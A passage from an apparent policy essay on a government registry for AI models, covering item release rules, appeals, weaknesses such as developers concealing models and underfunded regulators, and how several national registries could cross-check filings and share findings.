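Officials complete a harm test for each item they withhold beyond its release date in the table. The item becomes public after two more years unless an independent panel agrees to an extension. Details that could help someone make a weapon have no automatic release date, but the panel reviews them every two years.

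**Appeals.** A panel of one judge and two technical experts hears appeals. A developer has 14 days to appeal against an order, which stays in force during the appeal if people are in immediate danger. Anyone can appeal against a refusal to release an item, and the panel reads the item before it decides. The advocates can appeal if the office closes an inquiry without acting.

### Where the design is still weak

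This registry does best on public rules, since anyone can read the threshold, the deadlines and nearly all of the triggers. It also does fairly well on the independent check, because the inspector general's auditors, the advocates and the legislative committees' technical staff all work outside the regulator's office and can read the whole index. But a president or prime minister could weaken that check by leaving the posts of inspector general and advocate empty. The law should name a deputy for each post who takes over automatically when it is vacant.

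Ensuring that developers provide true and complete information remains a problem. A developer could leave a secret model off the index, and the access log would show nothing because there would be no report to open. Whistleblowers, computing-power records and surprise inspections make this riskier for the developer but cannot rule it out.

The regulator's competence depends on its funding. An operation with 30 staff, each costing $400,000 a year including equipment and secure offices, would need $12 million a year, more than Congress appropriated for the testing centre for 2026. Developers can also pay good engineers much more than a government can, so examiners may leave once they have gained experience.

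The power to suspend a use for 30 days would be enough to deal with a faulty monitor, but it would do little once someone has stolen the model weights. A director may also hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals or the army rely on, even if the law allows it.

The weakest part is the remedy for people harmed by a system. The registry lists models, but most harm to individuals comes from decisions by the models' users, such as banks and police forces. The advocates could discover that a model confuses people with similar names, but they could not learn from the index which banks use it or whom those banks have turned away. A separate law would have to provide for compensation and require the banks to tell their customers.

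### When several governments keep registries

With several registries, a developer that gives one regulator a flattering figure has to give the others the same figure or risk being caught if they compare filings. The regulators can do part of this comparison without sharing any secrets. If California and New York each require the same full file, they can compare the hashes they received, and a mismatch shows that the files differ. A mismatch is only a reason to ask questions, because even a harmless change to a date alters the hash.

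A second regulator can also publish findings that the first withholds. The United States and the United Kingdom assessed Kimi K3 jointly, so if the United States had refused to publish the assessment, the United Kingdom might still have done so. This works only if their agreement gives neither country a veto over publication. The EU's duty to consult the source of shared information before disclosing it could become an informal veto. Setting a release date for each document when it is first shared would prevent some delays in publication.

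More registries also give thieves more targets. If each of five registries has an independent 2 percent chance of a break-in each year, the chance of at least one break-in that year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10 percent. If all five hold full copies, every developer's file is only as safe as the copy held by the government with the weakest security. It would be safer for each government to keep a minimal index with shared entry numbers, and for inspectors from several governments to read the full file together at the developer's offices.

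Public-records laws differ between states, so a document that is secret in one may be open to requests in another. Governments could agree on which fields are public and let each government protect the rest. This would be better than copying the strictest exemption everywhere, which officials might otherwise do.

Several regulators may also each assume that another has read a report. They could make one regulator responsible for each developer, perhaps the developer's home government, and require it to tell the others when it closes an inquiry. The others should keep their right to inspect, because the home government has the most to gain from the company's success. Some countries will never join such an arrangement. The draft American bill would let the testing centre share information with similar bodies abroad, but not with those in countries that US law treats as adversaries, such as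 China. Neither side's registry would therefore help the other learn about a dangerous model before its release.
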